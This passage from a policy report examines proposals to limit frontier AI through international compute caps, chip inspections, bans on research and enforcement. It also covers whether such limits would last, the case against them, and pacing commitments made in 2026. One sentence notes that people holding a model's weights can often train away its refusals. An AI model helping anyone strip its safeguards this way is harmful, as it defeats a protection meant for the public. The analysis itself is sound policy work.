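Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the technical methods they review need years of development. Giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for the missing technology, but a government would then have to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors into its most sensitive data centres.

#### Forbidden research

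The agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- methods for training outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two restrictions would hold back chip progress by law, whatever happened to orders for AI chips. If governments interpreted the manufacturing rule broadly, it would also affect phones and PCs. Scher and colleagues include chip design because a more efficient data centre uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

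Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A technical body would draw the boundary and could move it as the field changed.

#### Checking and enforcement

Members could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and its host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the request would need the consent of every member of the governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also use their own intelligence agencies, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

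Penalties would begin with sanctions and other economic measures. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities, including those of countries that never joined. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it manufactures most AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest modelling this on Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

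### How long a training limit would last

Suppose a dangerous system would take R times the permitted compute, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. The system comes within the limit after

years = ln R / ln g

If the system would take 10^27 FLOP today, it needs 1,000 times the main limit in MIRI's draft. The table shows how long the limit would block it. The second column assumes that algorithms keep improving at their initial rate. The last two assume that the cap also freezes experiment compute, and they use the idea-production formula, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

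| Initial algorithmic progress per year | Progress continues at that rate | Experiment compute frozen, β = 0.3 | Experiment compute frozen, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 years | 21 years | About 900 years |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 13 years | About 560 years |
| 60x | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | About 240 years |

The centuries in the last column are a sign that improvements to current methods would nearly stop, not literal forecasts. Some other development, such as a different kind of AI, would probably end the limit's usefulness first.

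A cap on single training runs would not freeze experiment compute, since companies could use their chips for many smaller experiments. The second column is therefore the better guide for a simple cap, but its times may still be too short because part of the measured progress came from scale-dependent innovations. At Forethought's fixed-scale estimate of one efficiency doubling every 13 months, a 1,000-fold gain would take nearly 11 years.

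The 60-fold rate describes catch-up progress, so it applies best if someone trains a dangerous system before the limit takes effect and others can study it or use its answers. If nobody has built one, the slower rates are more relevant. A government that acted early would therefore gain a larger margin and probably lose it more slowly.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point to the Transformer, whose estimated sevenfold gain equals nearly two years of progress at a rate of threefold per year. Another gain of that size could arrive with little warning, perhaps before regulators agree on a new limit.

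#### Lowering the limit

Regulators can respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches earlier results with less compute. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

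Limits on compute can work for only a few years if algorithms keep improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the main limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within 4.2 years to keep excluding the same systems. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

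Hidden chips and better algorithms make each other more dangerous. At the same assumed speed, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to perform 10^27 operations, so it could not train the system in the example. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could train that system in a little over 14 months after three years of progress.

### What governments could not undo

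In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He uses a plan like MIRI's as his model and rates how easily governments could reverse each development.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, the creation or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of chips, training across many small sites, failure of research restrictions, society's dependence on AI |
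| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment, political influence of AI companies, refusal of inspections |

The contrast between algorithms and chips arises because researchers cannot unlearn a method, whereas police or inspectors may still find a missing chip, and chips wear out. Barnett adds that chips scattered among a great many owners would be harder to deal with than hidden facilities, and that such scattering might be practically permanent.

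A dangerous model would cause a similar problem. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a handful could run the finished model, and its weights might fit in about a terabyte of storage. A company that deleted its copy could not prove to a rival government that no others existed. Barnett therefore argues that governments must act before anyone trains such a model.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett gives no measure of how much proliferation would be too much. He sees the lack of a clear threshold as a reason to act early, because governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He recommends measures that would not slow AI now, such as recording where chips are, encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and keeping chipmaking equipment in only a few countries.

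*The Closing Window* also claims that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The claim holds if the goal is to stop progress itself. Capability would keep rising under a fixed limit on compute, because algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient in six months at the threefold annual rate and nearly eight times as efficient at the 60-fold rate.

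But a government may only want to keep a particular danger out of reach. A limit set at a thousandth of the compute needed for a dangerous system could do this for several years without restricting research. If the limit were set at half, algorithms improving threefold a year would make the system possible within the limit in less than eight months. The need for research restrictions therefore depends on how far the limit is below the compute a dangerous system would take, and governments cannot measure that gap while nobody knows how much compute that is.

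### Whether governments can restrict research

A research restriction can be useful without stopping every discovery. If it halved algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, the 1,000-fold margin would last more than 12 years instead of six.

#### Reasons it might work

Few people work on the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers for six leading models. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be essential.

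Governments could interview AI researchers regularly, keep track of where they work and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. Rivals would probably notice if many researchers disappeared into a secret project. Most researchers also want a legal job, a salary and the chance to publish. The draft cites a programme that employed former Soviet weapons scientists in civilian work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

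Compute monitoring would help enforce the research rules. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors could detect forbidden research by spotting an unfamiliar method. Researchers could still test new ideas secretly on small clusters, but some methods prove useful only at large scale.

#### Reasons it might fail

Much useful research takes too little compute for inspectors to notice. The most compute-intensive innovation from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP for all its experiments, well under the draft's limit for a single run. Entrants in the NanoGPT contest use eight H100s, half the number that anyone could own without monitoring. A limit on compute would allow their experiments, so only the research ban would stop them.

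The number of people who could contribute also grows quickly as the definition widens. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Some of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from universities, so watching only the largest companies would miss some important work.

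The boundary between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw. A team might look for a way to train a medical model on fewer patient records and find one that works just as well for general-purpose models. The draft counts selecting and creating training data as part of frontier methods, which makes sense if better data caused much of the past progress. But many ordinary companies also prepare data for AI, and they might not know whether they were breaking the law. Better ways of prompting a model can make it more capable, but they fall outside the definition of training methods because they do not change the model.

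Secret state programmes are a harder problem than private evasion. A government could keep a small team in a military laboratory and refuse access on security grounds. A country with no such programme might be unable to prove that it had none, and its rivals might start their own as a precaution. Large projects would be easier to detect because they need many people and chips, but a few researchers working on a method that needs little compute might never be noticed.

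AI systems that do research would weaken the ban further, because governments could no longer enforce it by watching people. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers train their models to refuse banned research. That would help with models that companies run themselves, but people who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals with a little training.

MIRI's draft lets companies run existing models freely, partly because those models did not seem able, in August 2025, to speed up research towards superintelligence much. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, reported that leading developers thought they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them.

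In the United States, the draft's ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research would also face serious constitutional objections. Courts would more readily accept conditions on funding and on the use of large computers, but those conditions would slow the best-equipped researchers most and have little effect on small projects.

### The case against controlling inputs

Opponents object to the harms restrictions would cause as well as the practical difficulties. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, harm industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. Exemptions for narrow applications would preserve some benefits, but scientists and doctors also use general-purpose models. Since nobody can know what discoveries people would have made with the next models, governments would have trouble comparing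 the lost benefits with the reduction in risk.

Members of the agreement would need permission to sell countries outside it AI chips or even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, though 28-nanometre technology is several generations behind the best. The threat of losing these supplies gives countries a reason to join, but it also gives excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industry, as China has done under American export controls.

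#### Concentration of power

The agreement would give two governments control over the world's most advanced AI research. Each could veto changes and refuse permission for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, including those in other countries. Inspectors would need records of chips and researchers, which a government could also use to watch its critics or favour certain companies.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might direct a superintelligence. That comparison matters only if someone can build and control such a system soon, so people who doubt this have less reason to accept new government powers now. Even some who want the option of restraint share the concern about power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* names centralised control and losing ground to authoritarian governments as central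 worries, and also mentions overhang and political backlash.

#### Incentives to cheat or leave

A country that secretly continued while others stopped could gain a large advantage, so each member would need confidence that the rest were complying. Many countries would also have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did.

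MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in place so people can keep using AI. This makes the halt less disruptive but easier to abandon, because a country that broke the agreement would already have the hardware for a large training run. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft instead requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters. A country determined to get ahead in AI would have little reason to obey either rule, and the remaining members might have to choose between a military attack and accepting its departure.

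Mistrust between the likely leaders makes this worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the United States first focused on compute to prevent misuse of AI in general, and later to slow China. Chinese officials could see a proposal for shared limits as a continuation of that policy. Scher and Thiergart, however, note that strong American controls over chips and model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, since the United States could then regulate the leading developers at home.

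#### Regulating use instead

Another view is that governments should regulate how people use AI, not the inputs used to build it. The same model can help design a medicine or attack a power station, and regulators can't tell which it will be used for from the amount of compute used to train it. Safety tests, liability for harm and stronger defences against cyberattacks would address specific dangers without stopping unrelated research. Courts and regulators already have experience with most of these tools.

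This approach works best when harm is visible and reversible and someone identifiable is responsible. Supporters of input controls reply that a stolen or published model may have no responsible operator, and they doubt that defences would be ready in time. The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous future models will be and partly about whether society could respond after they appear.

*Radical Optionality* takes a position between the two. It warns that strict rules could push development to places with less oversight, and that uncertainty about the risks makes it hard to know what to restrict. It recommends that governments prepare now so that they can regulate quickly if evidence of danger appears. Barnett's recommendations on tracking chips serve a similar purpose, although he is more confident that governments will need to restrict inputs.

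### Pacing proposals in late 2026

By late 2026, 1,386 people from the leading AI companies had signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei called on companies to slow frontier development in September, and other major developers supported him. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which UA.News describes as ranging from in-house auditors to "speed limits". Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or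 licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of any model that was too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. This would restrict capability directly, which MIRI's researchers would prefer to do if they could. But a regulator would need a reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training or to stop the run in time, because a limit that works only after training would come too late for a model that is dangerous to create.

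The US government's commitments were narrower. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. They also aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The dates the White House announced are for audits and internal controls, not for limits on training compute or research.

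The United States also excluded China from its main international effort on AI supply chains. On 15 November, it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, agreed to protect AI technology and infrastructure from "hostile actors". Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the declaration does not name China but China's foreign ministry criticised "exclusive groupings" in response. The pact could help its members track chips and keep production in few countries, which Barnett recommends. It could also make China less willing to accept the shared inspections that a worldwide limit would need.
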